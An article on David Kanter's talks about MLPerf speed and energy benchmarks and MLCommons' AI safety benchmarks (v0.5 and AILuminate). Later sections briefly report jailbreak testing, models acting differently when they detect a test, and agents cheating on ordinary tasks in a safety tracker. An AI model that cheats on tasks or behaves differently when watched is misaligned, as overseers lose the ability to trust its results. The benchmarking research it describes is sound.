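# David Kanter's interviews and talks on AI benchmarking and safety measurement

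## Kanter, MLCommons and the case for standard speed tests, 2018 to 2023

David Kanter is a chip analyst and a founder of MLCommons, the nonprofit consortium behind MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for the speed and energy efficiency of AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed task with fixed rules, which companies run on their own systems so that anyone can compare the results. Some of the benchmarks cover training, which is adjusting a model's parameters on data until it performs a task well enough. Others cover inference, which is running the trained model to produce answers. Kanter was executive director of MLCommons until June 2024 and has been head of MLPerf since. Up to 2023 he spoke in public mostly about why the AI industry needed a common way to measure speed and how quickly speeds were improving.

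His background was in computer chips. He began writing for Real World Tech, a website for computer engineers, as a student at the University of Chicago, and ran the site after moving to Silicon Valley in 2005, according to Nutanix's *Shaping the Future of Enterprise AI with Intellectual Curiosity* (2025), a profile based on an interview. He then worked at a failed startup that designed a chip and its compiler together, and spent years consulting for companies such as Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. He was doing patent work for Cerebras, which makes AI chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, when a call went out for people to work on AI benchmarks. He went to one of the early meetings and took the notes. In Brave's *Measuring The Speed of AI Through Benchmarks*, a podcast interview from spring 2024, he joked that he began as a secretary in the *Mad Men* sense and ended as one in the Ban Ki-moon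 sense. Between those roles, he led the work on MLPerf's inference tests.

According to MLCommons' chronology, engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley first met to work on MLPerf in February 2018 and published its first training results that December. At first the effort relied on informal agreements and consensus. Kanter said in a January 2021 Practical AI interview, *Accelerating ML innovation at MLCommons*, that the founders knew this would work for only so long. They launched MLCommons in December 2020 as a permanent organization for the tests.

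Academics join MLCommons for free, and companies pay for membership. Kanter described the funding as "exactly like NPR", the American public radio network, including the branded clothing. The founding board included people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google and Intel, and by November 2023 MLCommons (2023) counted more than 125 members. The staff was still small in 2024, at about a dozen, and perhaps 200 people from member organisations worked alongside them.

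The companies that pay for MLPerf also compete in it. In 2021 MLCommons appointed as its treasurer an executive of Graphcore, a British chip company that was entering its own processors in the tests. Kanter's answer to this conflict of interest, in the Practical AI interview, was that a benchmarking body has to behave like a court, above reproach and open to all. Rivalry is probably the better safeguard. Each competitor has a reason to make sure the others don't skew the tests, and they check one another's entries before publication.

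### How a training test works

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the method; Kanter is one of its many co-authors. The first round's image test, for example, trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset, which has 1.28 million labelled photographs for training and 50,000 for checking. A system's speed result counted only if the model classified at least 74.9% of the checking photographs correctly at the first guess. The organisers raised this quality target to 75.9% for the second round.

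An entrant starts from a reference version of the program and rewrites it to run well on its own system under test, meaning the combination of hardware, software and model. The clock starts when the system first touches the data and stops when the model reaches the target. The measured time excludes starting up the machines, converting the files into a convenient format, and up to 20 minutes of setting up the model, because these steps would take up a far larger share of a short test than of a real training job.

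Training time also depends on chance. A model starts from random numbers and trains on its examples in random order, so the same machine can take noticeably longer on one run than on the next. Entrants therefore run each image test five times and every other test ten times, and MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. The organisers chose these numbers of runs so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5% of each other on image tests and within 10% on the others. A 3% lead on a translation test is therefore weak evidence that one system is faster.

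MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, entrants train mathematically equivalent models and may adjust only a short list of settings, so a difference in time reflects the system. In the open division, they may change the model and the training method as long as they keep the dataset and the quality measure. The closed division addressed a problem with DAWNBench, an earlier contest that also timed training to a set accuracy but gave entrants so much freedom that it was difficult to compare machines fairly.

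The benchmark times a full training run, though counting the operations or images a system processes per second would take only a minute, because a vendor can raise that number in ways that make training worse. Doing the arithmetic with fewer digits is faster, but the model may then need more passes through the data or never reach full accuracy, which becomes clear only late in a complete training run. Processing more images between updates to the model also keeps the chips busier, but in the ResNet test, Mattson and colleagues found that going from about 4,000 images at a time to 16,000 raised the number of passes needed from about 64 to more than 80, and the total computation by 30%. If that change let a vendor's system process 20% more images per second, the customer would still wait about 8% longer for a trained model.

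Measuring time to a required accuracy prevents that trick, because any shortcut that hurts learning makes the run take longer. In *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance*, slides for a talk at the ModSim workshop, Kanter (2021) listed the measure's drawbacks as heavy computation and high variance, and called it the "least bad choice". Results can still be distorted. The dataset for the first recommendation test was so small that it could fit entirely in memory, which made the test's demands on memory unrealistically light. A company can also win by using more chips.

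### The case for a common standard

Kanter argued for MLPerf mostly through comparisons. In the Practical AI interview, he compared the AI industry before MLPerf to the United Nations without translation headsets. In the Brave interview, he said it was like buying a car from three sellers, one of whom quotes the acceleration, another the braking distance, while the third mentions the airbags. Each fact is useful, but the buyer can't use them to compare the cars. He told the car story again in 2026.

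Mattson and colleagues counted at least five variants of ResNet-50 in circulation, so two companies quoting a training time for "ResNet-50" had often timed different programs. Kanter recalled that MLPerf had to create another version, with features of the existing ones, to get one that would run everywhere.

Kanter said in an interview for *The quest to measure A.I*, a Fortune newsletter (Vanian, 2021), that he hoped MLCommons could be a kind of Switzerland for the industry. He also said that "benchmarks and metrics are about really defining what 'better' means". This is a larger claim than the one about car buyers, because a buyer's guide only describes the market, whereas a definition of "better" shapes what engineers work on next. Kanter wanted benchmarks to have that influence. He told Brave that the point of a benchmark was to set common goals and push the whole industry towards them,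 and that he had no interest in getting vendors to beat each other up.

That makes it important to choose the right tests. Kanter's reply, to Practical AI, was that a benchmark that points five or six degrees off north still moves the industry in the right direction. That seems fair for speed, because a system that trains one large model quickly will usually train a similar one quickly too. It is less obviously fair for things harder to define.

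The usefulness of a standard test also depends on who enters it, and at first few companies did. In the second training round, in July 2019, Google, Nvidia and Intel were the only companies in the closed division, and Intel entered only one of the six tests, according to AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019). By November 2023 there were 19 organisations and more than 200 results. A buyer comparing chips had less choice than those figures suggest, because many entrants were server makers and cloud companies using the same supplier's chips. Most entries in the December 2021 round used Nvidia's processors, as IEEE Spectrum reported in an article that BINUS University reposted as *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore’s Law*. Kanter has compared entering to an Ironman race, where finishing at all is an achievement. He meant it as praise for the entrants, but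 the difficulty also helps explain why some companies don't enter.

### Datasets and openness

Kanter wanted MLCommons to produce speed tests, public datasets, and conventions for moving models between computers (a project called MLCube). He told Practical AI that even companies with huge private stores of data mostly used public datasets in their published research, since those let others check the work. He took ImageNet as his example, and the first dataset project was People's Speech, a collection of recordings for training speech recognition. He described it as some 87,000 hours of audio, 30 or 40 times more than anything then public. According to NVIDIA, the dataset held 30,000 hours, all in English, when MLCommons made it generally available. A companion dataset covered 50 languages, but only with single spoken keywords. The two datasets fell well short of what Kanter had told Fortune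 he hoped for in languages like Portuguese, which has hundreds of millions of speakers and little public data.

On an October 2022 panel, transcribed in Open Source Initiative's *Exploring the business side of AI*, Kanter said that MLCommons had built its speech datasets only from recordings whose licences allowed commercial use. He admitted that the licensing of ImageNet was, "to put it politely, a quagmire", and that some of MLPerf's own tests depended on it. He wanted to fix this, but everyone had always used ImageNet. He also said that privacy law lets people withdraw their data, so a dataset containing personal information can change, which is a problem for benchmarks because they need fixed datasets.

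On the same panel, Kanter gave his clearest early account of what MLCommons should leave alone. He looked for "grudging consensus", where a few members grumble but nobody leaves the room crying, and avoided subjects where he couldn't get it, such as a dataset for face recognition. He did not think it was his job to dictate policy to members, but he thought that if society decided a system should be equally accurate for men and women, MLCommons could help turn that into a test. MLCommons set up a working group on AI safety a year later.

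### Did the gains outrun Moore's law?

Kanter's favourite evidence that benchmarks work was the rate of improvement. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2021 that gains on MLPerf had "managed to dramatically outstrip Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At a press briefing in June 2023, covered in VentureBeat's *MLPerf 3.0 benchmark adds LLMs and shows dramatic rise in AI training*, he put the gain since 2018 at 30 to 50 times, "about 10X faster than Moore's Law". In a message to members that November, *Congratulations to MLPerf Training and HPC on new benchmarks and results!*, Kanter (2023) reported gains of 32 to 49 times over five years on the oldest tests. In 2024 he told Brave the gain was close to 50 times.

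The arithmetic partly supports him. Doubling every two years for five years gives a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The MLPerf gains were six to nine times larger than that, so "10X" is the top of the range, and it compares total gains rather than pace. A 49-fold gain in five years is a doubling roughly every 11 months, a little over twice the pace of Moore's law.

The two numbers are hard to compare because Moore's law is about a single chip, while Kanter's figures track the best result in each round, which can come from a machine of any size.

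IEEE Spectrum estimated that denser transistors would account for a little more than a doubling in performance between the first round and June 2021, while the best results had improved by 6.8 to 11 times. That leaves a factor of three to five for everything else, including better chip designs.

Software's contribution is the easiest to isolate, because some companies entered the same hardware again. Mattson and colleagues found that the best 16-chip systems became 1.3 times faster on average between the first two rounds, which were six months apart, even though several quality targets had gone up. Some of that gain came from changes to the rules. Kanter's 2021 slides show speedups of up to 2.1 times on identical machines over the first three rounds. That is impressive for new software on old hardware, and it is the best evidence that the competition itself did some good.

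In those same first six months, the number of chips used for the fastest results also grew by an average of 5.5 times. NVIDIA's largest entry in the first round used 640 of its graphics processors (GPUs). Its record run in November 2023 used 10,752, according to NVIDIA's *Acing the Test*.

The effect is clearest in a result that Kanter singled out. In the press release for that round, he called it exciting to see "2.8X better performance in mere months" on the test based on GPT-3, a large language model. The record in June was 10.9 minutes, on 3,584 GPUs. NVIDIA cut it to 3.92 minutes in November, but used three times as many GPUs, so performance per GPU fell slightly.

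Getting a 2.8-fold speedup from three times as many chips took good engineering as well as more hardware. Tripling the chips normally gives well under triple the speed, because chips in a bigger cluster spend more time communicating and the model usually needs more computation to reach the same accuracy. In results that the cloud company CoreWeave entered in 2026, four times as many GPUs made training 2.7 times faster, according to the figures in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026). At the 2023 briefing, Kanter openly named bigger systems as one of the causes of the speedup, and in his 2021 slides he warned against comparing performance per chip between a machine with 8 processors and one with 4,000.

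As a rough estimate, dividing the 49-fold gain by 5.7 for denser transistors and by 2.1 for software leaves a factor of about four for better chip designs and larger systems together. The software figure is a maximum from the early rounds only, so the true split could be quite different.

Training became almost 50 times faster for a laboratory that could afford the largest cluster on the market. The gain was smaller for a laboratory with a fixed budget, but MLPerf results don't show how much smaller because they list the number of chips and not the price. Mattson and colleagues had looked for a common measure of cost and concluded that none would work across rented, purchased and unreleased machines.

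## The case for measuring AI safety, October 2023 to December 2024

MLCommons, which had focused on measuring speed, took up AI safety in October 2023. In *Forming an AI Safety Working Group at MLC*, Kanter (2023) told members on October 26 that a new group would build AI safety benchmarks. He wrote that there was a lot of concern about AI safety, "much of it offering little in the way of technically addressing the problem". He thanked Peter Mattson, a Google engineer and the president of MLCommons, for spending nine months putting the group together.

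The first participants included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the companies with the most at stake in the grades helped design the test. MLCommons announced the same day that the first benchmarks would test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Kanter said in the press statement that the group would start with open source models and move on to others once the method was proven. This order made sense because anyone can download an open model and test it without the developer's cooperation.

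The field had many safety tests but no common one. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 by March 2024. Developers who reported safety results mostly chose their own small selection of tests. Buyers therefore had no common test for comparing chatbots, just as buyers of AI chips had none before MLPerf.

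### Definable harm and crash ratings

Kanter gave his fullest account of the project to Brave in spring 2024. He said MLCommons wanted to build tools that test language models for "definable harm". His first example was bias, and he also mentioned models that say false or offensive things and company chatbots that go off topic. He thought that listing harms explicitly and testing for each one would focus developers' attention, and that the results would give the public and policymakers some confidence. MLPerf had turned something that was "much more art than science" into a matter of measurement, and he thought the same should be done for AI safety.

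He compared the end product to a car's crash rating. The engineering that makes a car safe is complicated, but a buyer can look up the car, see five stars and feel comfortable driving children in it. MLCommons had made the same comparison in its October press release.

When asked where the demand for safety was greatest, Kanter said he worried more about chatbots that talk to the public than about models that write code. This was reasonable at the time, because a programmer usually read a model's code before running it. It is less convincing for agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, because an agent can run its own code before anyone reads it.

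The host also asked about regulation, shortly after the European Union had passed its AI Act. Kanter said he didn't like to prescribe policy, partly because he ran a technical organisation. MLCommons had joined an AI safety consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, and he expected regulators to find the tools useful. But he didn't think toolmakers should dictate what a society finds acceptable. He pointed out that California differs from Texas and that software companies have different cultures.

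It is harder to stay neutral when measuring safety than when measuring speed, because someone has to make a moral judgment about which answers are unsafe before a safety test can be scored.

### How AI Safety v0.5 worked

The working group released a proof of concept, AI Safety v0.5, in April 2024. In the announcement by MLCommons (2024), Kanter recalled what MLPerf had done for speed and predicted that the safety work would be "just as foundational and transformative".

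*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group first listed 13 hazard categories, meaning classes of harmful response, and then wrote tests for seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, hate, and suicide and self-harm.

The group produced the prompts by combining 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb", with 32 templates, such as "I want to know how to". This gave 43,090 prompts, many of them similar. Nearly two thirds were about hate, because the group repeated the same sentences for many different kinds of people. The prompts imitated typical, malicious and vulnerable users. Each test was a single question and answer.

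The group then gave every prompt to 13 open models, which produced 560,170 answers. That was too many for people to read, so the group used Llama Guard, Meta's model for flagging unsafe text, to check each one. It flagged 4.8% as unsafe.

To check the judge, three trained annotators labelled 1,320 of the answers. They found only 358 of the 660 flagged answers unsafe, along with 88 of the 660 that Llama Guard had passed. Llama Guard was therefore right on 70.4% of the sample. It was more accurate on unflagged answers, which made up most of the full set, so Vidgen and colleagues estimated its overall accuracy at 85.6% and concluded that it was good enough for a proof of concept.

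If the error rates from the sample held for all the answers, about 15% of them were unsafe, three times as many as Llama Guard flagged. It caught only about one in six of the unsafe answers. A judge that called every answer safe would then have been 84.7% accurate. These estimates are rough, and probably too harsh, because the sample over-represented the less safe models. Even so, Llama Guard's mistakes could easily have been larger than the differences between models that the ratings were supposed to show.

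The last step turned percentages into ratings. For each hazard, the group compared a model with a reference, which was the worst performer of three good open models. Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers to 1% of the prompts in one category:

| Unsafe answers | Compared with the reference | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Below the fixed limit of 0.1% | Low risk |
| 0.4% | Less than half | Moderate-low risk |
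| 1% | The same | Moderate risk |
| 3% | Three times as many | Moderate-high risk |
| 5% | Five times as many | High risk |

Only the top rating has a fixed threshold. The others depend on the reference, whose actual rate of unsafe answers ranged from 0.3% for weapons to 3% for sex-related crimes. A model that gave unsafe answers to 5% of the prompts about sex-related crimes would therefore rate as moderate risk, while one that did so for 1.3% of the weapons prompts would rate as high risk. This is somewhat reasonable, because the scale adjusts to what models can currently achieve in each category. But two models with the same rating can give harmful answers at very different rates.

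A model's overall rating was its worst rating in any category. Five of the 13 models were rated high risk, four moderate, four moderate-low and none low. The group withheld the models' names and warned against using v0.5 to judge whether any real system was safe.

### What AILuminate changed

The full benchmark, AILuminate, came out in December 2024. Kanter had by then moved to running MLPerf. In the launch announcement by MLCommons (2024), Mattson and Rebecca Weiss, the new executive director, spoke for the project, and Mattson compared AI models to cars and planes.

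*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the new design, which has 12 hazard categories and tests all of them. The additions include privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on matters such as health and law. Three outside suppliers wrote most of the 24,000 prompts. Developers can request 12,000 of these for practice. MLCommons keeps the other 12,000 secret for the official test, which has 1,000 prompts per category.

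A panel of several models replaced Llama Guard as the judge. MLCommons trained some of them on answers that people had labelled, and it also keeps the panel's exact make-up secret. A developer with a copy of the judge could use it to filter out every answer that would lose marks, so that even a flawed system would get a perfect score. The designers tuned the panel to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, and as a result it flags many safe ones. It also wrongly flags safe answers from the reference systems, which removes some but not all of the distortion from the grades. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

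The ratings also got friendlier names. A system is rated Excellent if at most 0.1% of its answers are unsafe. Very Good means at most half the reference's rate of unsafe answers, Good means a similar rate, Fair means at least one and a half times the rate, and Poor means at least three times. The model at 3% in the example above would now be rated Poor.

The new scale is less strict in one respect, because the overall grade pools the answers from all the categories, whereas v0.5 used the grade of the worst one. Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers to 1% of the prompts in every category, and a chatbot does so for 0.5% in eleven categories and 10% in the twelfth. The chatbot's average is about 1.3%, which earns a Good. Under the old rule it would have been rated high risk. A crash rating was attractive because buyers wouldn't have to look any further, but here buyers have to check the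 grades MLCommons publishes for each hazard to find the weak category.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the first results, this time with the systems' names. None of the 15 systems was rated Excellent. Four were rated Very Good: two of Anthropic's Claude models, Google's small Gemma 2 and a Microsoft Phi model. Eight were rated Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Two models from the French company Mistral were rated Fair, and OLMo, an older research model that MLCommons had included as a control, was rated Poor.

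The Mistral results are the most informative because MLCommons tested both models with and without a filter checking their output. Both rose from Fair to Good with the filter. The grade therefore applies to the complete product, and a company that uses the same model without the filter can't rely on the Good grade.

By 2026 AILuminate had grown into a family of tests. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, these tests had covered 109 models and included safety tests in English, French and Chinese. There was also a draft test of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and a group was working on tests for agents. The main safety test still used single questions and answers.

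### Can safety have an MLPerf?

Kanter's prediction that the safety work would prove as foundational as MLPerf depends on how similar the two problems are. MLPerf measures how many minutes a system takes to reach an agreed accuracy, a result people can't dispute even if they disagree with the choice of task. AILuminate instead counts unsafe answers, using a panel of fallible models to identify them.

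The panel needs rules, and these contain many of the judgements Kanter wanted to leave to society. A chatbot may give medical or legal advice if it adds a disclaimer, and the judges ignore whether the advice is correct. It may write a scene in which one bank robber encourages another, but it may not itself encourage a robbery. These choices are sensible, but other people would have made different ones. Ghosh and colleagues say that a multilingual team wrote the guidelines in line with American cultural norms and held no public comment period. The design leaves some room for disagreement, since an organisation for which sexual content is harmless can leave that category out.

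Governments may also want their own tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Chinese authorities had begun building one. The risks of concern include data leaks and hallucinations, which are falsehoods a model presents as fact. AILuminate does not test for factual accuracy in general.

Secrecy is another difference between AILuminate and MLPerf, and probably the most important one. MLPerf entrants know the task in advance and check one another's results. AILuminate's official prompts are secret because a developer who knew them could train a model to refuse those and little else. Outsiders therefore have to trust MLCommons more than they did with MLPerf. The secrecy is incomplete, since testing a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers means sending the developer the prompts, a weakness that Ghosh and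 colleagues acknowledge. MLCommons holds spare prompts in reserve and can ban developers who break its rules.

AILuminate counts only harmful answers, so a chatbot that refused every request would earn an Excellent. MLCommons again relies on rules, which discourage developers from raising their scores without making their systems safer, and it may exclude those who do. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December 2026 that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. That seems the better design for buyers, who want a chatbot that is both safe and helpful.

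### Criticisms of safety benchmarks

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to measure how far users can rely on benchmarks. They listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, then scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on how well they guard against these. All 26 carried significant risk in at least one respect. AILuminate came first with an average of 74, against 41 for v0.5, and much of its lead came from secrecy. Its weakest score, 51, was for comprehensiveness, roughly whether the prompts cover as much as a user would assume. McGregor also worked on AILuminate, which is a reason for some caution about its first place and makes its low score for comprehensiveness more believable.

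Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, says AILuminate and other widely used tests understate risk because they stop after one exchange, while a real attacker would try again after a refusal. MLCommons had already conceded most of this. Ghosh and colleagues wrote that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get many more unsafe answers, and they described a PRISM Eval trial in which a few rounds of automatic rewording raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78%.

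The draft jailbreak test is MLCommons' practical answer. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than in the ordinary test. This supports Cisco's criticism and means that an ordinary AILuminate grade is a poor guide to how well a chatbot will resist a user determined to jailbreak it.

Some evidence supports Kanter's view that safety can be measured. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to reproduce a model's full score, which wouldn't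 be possible if the scores were mostly noise.

The same study is evidence against a single star rating, because a model can be both strict and untruthful, and an average hides that. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that models may behave differently when they detect a test. A car cannot detect a crash test, so its rating is easier to trust.

MLPerf became foundational partly because the industry adopted one test, and partly because Kanter could point to rapid gains in speed. AILuminate has made progress on adoption, with 109 models tested, but by the end of 2026 it was one of several competing measures. Its grades make improvement harder to show, because the reference gets stricter as open models get safer. A chatbot could halve its rate of unsafe answers and still get the same grade. The underlying percentages could show the trend if MLCommons kept the same prompts and judge, but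 it needs to change both to stay ahead of developers. On this evidence, the safety work has been useful but hasn't yet matched MLPerf.

### The risks Kanter named

In his 2023 message, Kanter listed toxicity, misinformation and bias, "among many others", as risks that language models had made worse. These and the off-topic chatbots he described to Brave are nearly all the specific harms he named in this period. AILuminate tests for only some of them, and it doesn't test whether a chatbot wanders off topic. Its hate category covers part of what he meant by toxicity, and its defamation category covers falsehoods that could damage a living person's reputation.

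It doesn't test for bias either, although bias was his first example of a definable harm. Bias usually shows up as a pattern over many answers, such as describing men and women in the same job differently, so a judge who sees one answer at a time can't detect it. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pilot study that compares answers to pairs of prompts differing only in gender, but it covers only stereotypes about men and women documented in the English-speaking United States.

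In the October message, the press statement and the Brave interview, Kanter did not mention loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will pursue goals of their own in ways that people can't stop. He had a chance to raise it when Brave's host suggested that talk of AI safety could be hyperbolic, but he answered that new technology can be intimidating and went on to discuss false and offensive output. Vidgen and other colleagues of Kanter's mention "rogue AI agents" among the serious harms that unsafe AI could cause, but neither v0.5 nor AILuminate v1.0 has a category for them.

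A test made of single questions could hardly have included loss of control, which concerns what a system does over many steps, often when it detects no monitoring. In early 2024 there was little agreement on how to measure that, but some of it has since become measurable. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from late 2026, has a section on loss of control that reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating on a task falls far short of escaping human control, but it is a definable harm in Kanter's sense. It comes from agents doing work for their users, whereas he had expected the main concern to be chatbots talking to customers.

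## Answering sceptics as head of MLPerf, June 2024 to 2025

Kanter stopped running MLCommons on 26 June 2024, between the releases of the safety prototype and the full benchmark. Rebecca Weiss became interim executive director. Kanter became head of MLPerf, reporting to the board rather than to her.

Kanter, Weiss and Mattson each wrote to members that day, in a thread titled *MLCommons Leadership Evolution* (2024). Mattson wrote that the safety benchmark could benefit society and make buying AI less uncertain. Weiss, who had already spent six months on the safety work, promised version 1.0 by the end of the year. Kanter didn't mention the safety benchmark. He came closest when he wrote that he hoped tests for cars would lead to safer transport. He wanted tests that every member could run on their own phones and PCs, and he saw opportunities in cars, storage, networking and inference APIs,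 the interfaces through which other programs send requests to a model. The idea for inference APIs became MLPerf Endpoints in 2026.

The omission is weak evidence about his views, because he was describing his new job and Weiss was now responsible for the safety work. The captions for his January 2025 talks still call him executive director, although he introduced himself as head of MLPerf in one of those talks, *MLCommons MLPerf Storage* (2025). The programme for a keynote that September also used the old title.

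In November 2024 he was a guest on @HPCpodcast, a show about supercomputing. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons’ David Kanter on AI Benchmarks and What They’re Telling Us*, he talked about how MLCommons manages its growing set of benchmarks and how to interpret the results. Lenovo, which enters its own servers in MLPerf, sponsored the episode.

### Does AI need so much computing power?

Kanter spoke to a tougher audience on 29 January 2025 at AI Field Day 6, an event in San Jose where companies present to invited technologists who can interrupt. In his main talk there, *MLCommons and MLPerf* (2025), he called them professional sceptics, and several nodded.

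He began by explaining why AI needs fast computers, calling its need for computing power "tremendous and insatiable". Researchers at Baidu had found that once a model has enough data to learn anything useful, its error falls steadily as the data grows, until only unpredictable errors remain. Learning from more data takes a bigger model, and both take more computation. He showed figures, by then a few years old, in which the largest language models grew 250-fold every two years and the computation needed to train them grew 750-fold.

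Someone in the audience then brought up DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a model that performed about as well as the best American ones and, by the company's own account, had cost far less to train. The questioner asked whether the industry really knew how much computing power it needed. Kanter answered that DeepSeek had still used a great deal, and had shown that clever algorithms and careful tuning get more out of the same computing power. He thought this supported his argument, because he had just listed those factors himself, alongside better chips and larger systems.

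That is right, but MLPerf would probably have missed much of what DeepSeek achieved. It measures how fast a machine does a fixed amount of work, and DeepSeek claimed that less work was needed. Entrants in the closed division may not change the number of layers in a model or remove any of its weights. A company that invents a cheaper kind of model can show it only in the open division, where results aren't directly comparable. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for training algorithms, AlgoPerf, which Kanter credited with reviving interest in a method called Shampoo.

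Another delegate objected that Kanter's favourite chart, which compares MLPerf's gains with Moore's law, mixes runs on a handful of GPUs with runs on thousands. Kanter agreed, but said it was fair to count the added machines because customers want larger systems. He added that the training job stays the same size, so extra machines help only if they finish the same work sooner, which takes serious engineering.

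This is a good reason to measure large systems, but not to compare them with a law about single chips. Later results supported him better. Genkina reported in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, for IEEE Spectrum, that the largest entry in a 2025 round used 8,192 GPUs, down from more than 10,000 in earlier rounds, even though the main language test had become much harder. An engineer at Hewlett Packard Enterprise told her that work that once needed 16 servers now needed four.

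### Measuring energy

The audience also asked whether MLCommons measured AI's effects on the environment and on people, as Emily Bender and her co-authors had urged in a paper on whether language models can be too big. Kanter said the talk would cover this "peripherally" and pointed to MLPerf Power, the energy tests he had helped to start. *MLPerf Power* (2024), a paper he co-wrote, describes a method that 20 organisations developed to test systems from microwatt sensors to megawatt clusters.

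The entrant connects a small system to a power meter and runs the usual speed test. For a training cluster, the entrant measures the computers' power use and either measures or estimates the network's, according to MLCommons slides from the same week, The IT Press Tour's *MLCommons* (2025). Energy is average power multiplied by time. A server that averages 10 kilowatts and reaches the quality target in 30 minutes uses 5 kilowatt-hours. One that averages 25 kilowatts and takes 15 minutes uses 6.25 kilowatt-hours, so it is faster but less efficient. MLPerf therefore reports time and energy together.

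One delegate kept asking about cooling until Kanter conceded that the method leaves some of it out. It counts the fans inside a machine but not the outermost cooling loop of the data centre. The same machine therefore gets the same score in an efficient building and a wasteful one. That is fair to the machine's maker, but it understates the environmental impact.

A larger problem is that efficiency measures energy per job, while environmental impact also depends on the number and size of the jobs. Kanter's own slides showed the computation for the largest models growing 750-fold every two years, while the best MLPerf gain was about 50-fold in six years, partly from using more chips. At anything like those rates, total energy use rises even as machines become more efficient. MLPerf Power also doesn't address the effects on people.

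Few companies report power results. Kanter announced the first ones for training in June 2024, in *Congratulations to MLPerf Training on new benchmarks, results and power measurement*, and they all came from one company, Sustainable Metal Cloud. In the next training round, that November, Dell was the only one of 17 entrants to report power. Kanter told Nutanix, in *Guiding Enterprise IT Hardware Buyers into the AI Future* (2025), that he hoped more companies would follow. Only Lenovo reported power in the next training round, so there was nothing to compare its result with, as Genkina complained.

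According to her article, Lenovo used 1,698 kilowatt-hours to adapt a language model on two GPUs, enough to heat a small home for a winter. That figure is probably a thousand times too high. A machine with two such chips draws a few kilowatts, so it would have had to run for weeks to use that much energy. A server with eight chips normally finishes the test within an hour. The mistake wasn't obvious because there was no other entry to compare it with.

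Turnout is probably low because power results do little for a company that wants a speed record. According to the MLCommons slides, a speed result from a power run isn't comparable with an ordinary one, because entrants set their chips' voltage and frequency differently when energy counts. A company that reports power therefore does extra work for a result that may look slower. Kanter publicly thanked the companies that did it and invited others to join them, but only two of the 27 entrants in the September 2025 inference round reported power. Buyers could change this more easily than he could, by refusing to consider machines without a power result.

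### Who can check the results?

Several delegates wanted results to be traceable to their source. Kanter said that if he claimed to have jumped 50 feet in the air, they would doubt him until he mentioned the trampoline and let them try it. MLPerf entrants examine one another's results before publication. MLCommons then posts the logs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with everything else needed to repeat the run. Some benchmarks also have audits, where Kanter thinks they make sense.

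He most liked a side effect of this openness, that each company has to publish its best method. Customers can copy the method or see how to adapt it, for example if their own machines are in two distant data centres. In *AI Field Day 6*, his notes as a delegate, Jay Cuthrell (2025) recalled a saying about vendors, "if you have to ask, they can tell you anything". Cuthrell also thought openness was the best remedy.

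In practice hardly anyone can repeat the biggest runs. The smallest entry in the hardest training test of 2025 used 512 GPUs, so most customers have to trust that competitors read the logs carefully. The storage test is much easier to repeat because it needs no GPUs. Curtis Anderson, who helps lead that work, explained in the storage session that the software requests a batch of data, pauses for as long as a real chip would take to process it and then requests the next.

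Even an expensive check can deter false claims, because a company knows a rival might make it. The alternatives are worse. Cerebras said in 2025 that its chips ran models more than twice as fast as NVIDIA's newest, based on measurements by Artificial Analysis, which sends requests to commercial services without controlling how they run the model. Genkina pointed out that this wasn't a like-for-like comparison. NVIDIA also publicised both reviewed and unreviewed results, so buyers still have to ask which are which. Alongside its official results in April 2025, it publicised an unverified speed of nearly 900,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025).

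### Training to the test

One delegate thought the real problem with tests such as SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software, was that a developer may have trained its model with the test in mind. Logs record what the model did but not how the developer trained it. Kanter called this an intrinsic difficulty of measuring how accurately a model does a task, and said "that's actually not what we're doing" with MLPerf, where accuracy is only a threshold.

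This is a good answer for MLPerf, because a company gets no extra credit for accuracy above the threshold and so would gain nothing by teaching the model the answers. The threshold also rules out shortcuts that make the answers too inaccurate. By April 2025 some entrants were running models with four-bit numbers, and their results counted only because the answers were still accurate enough.

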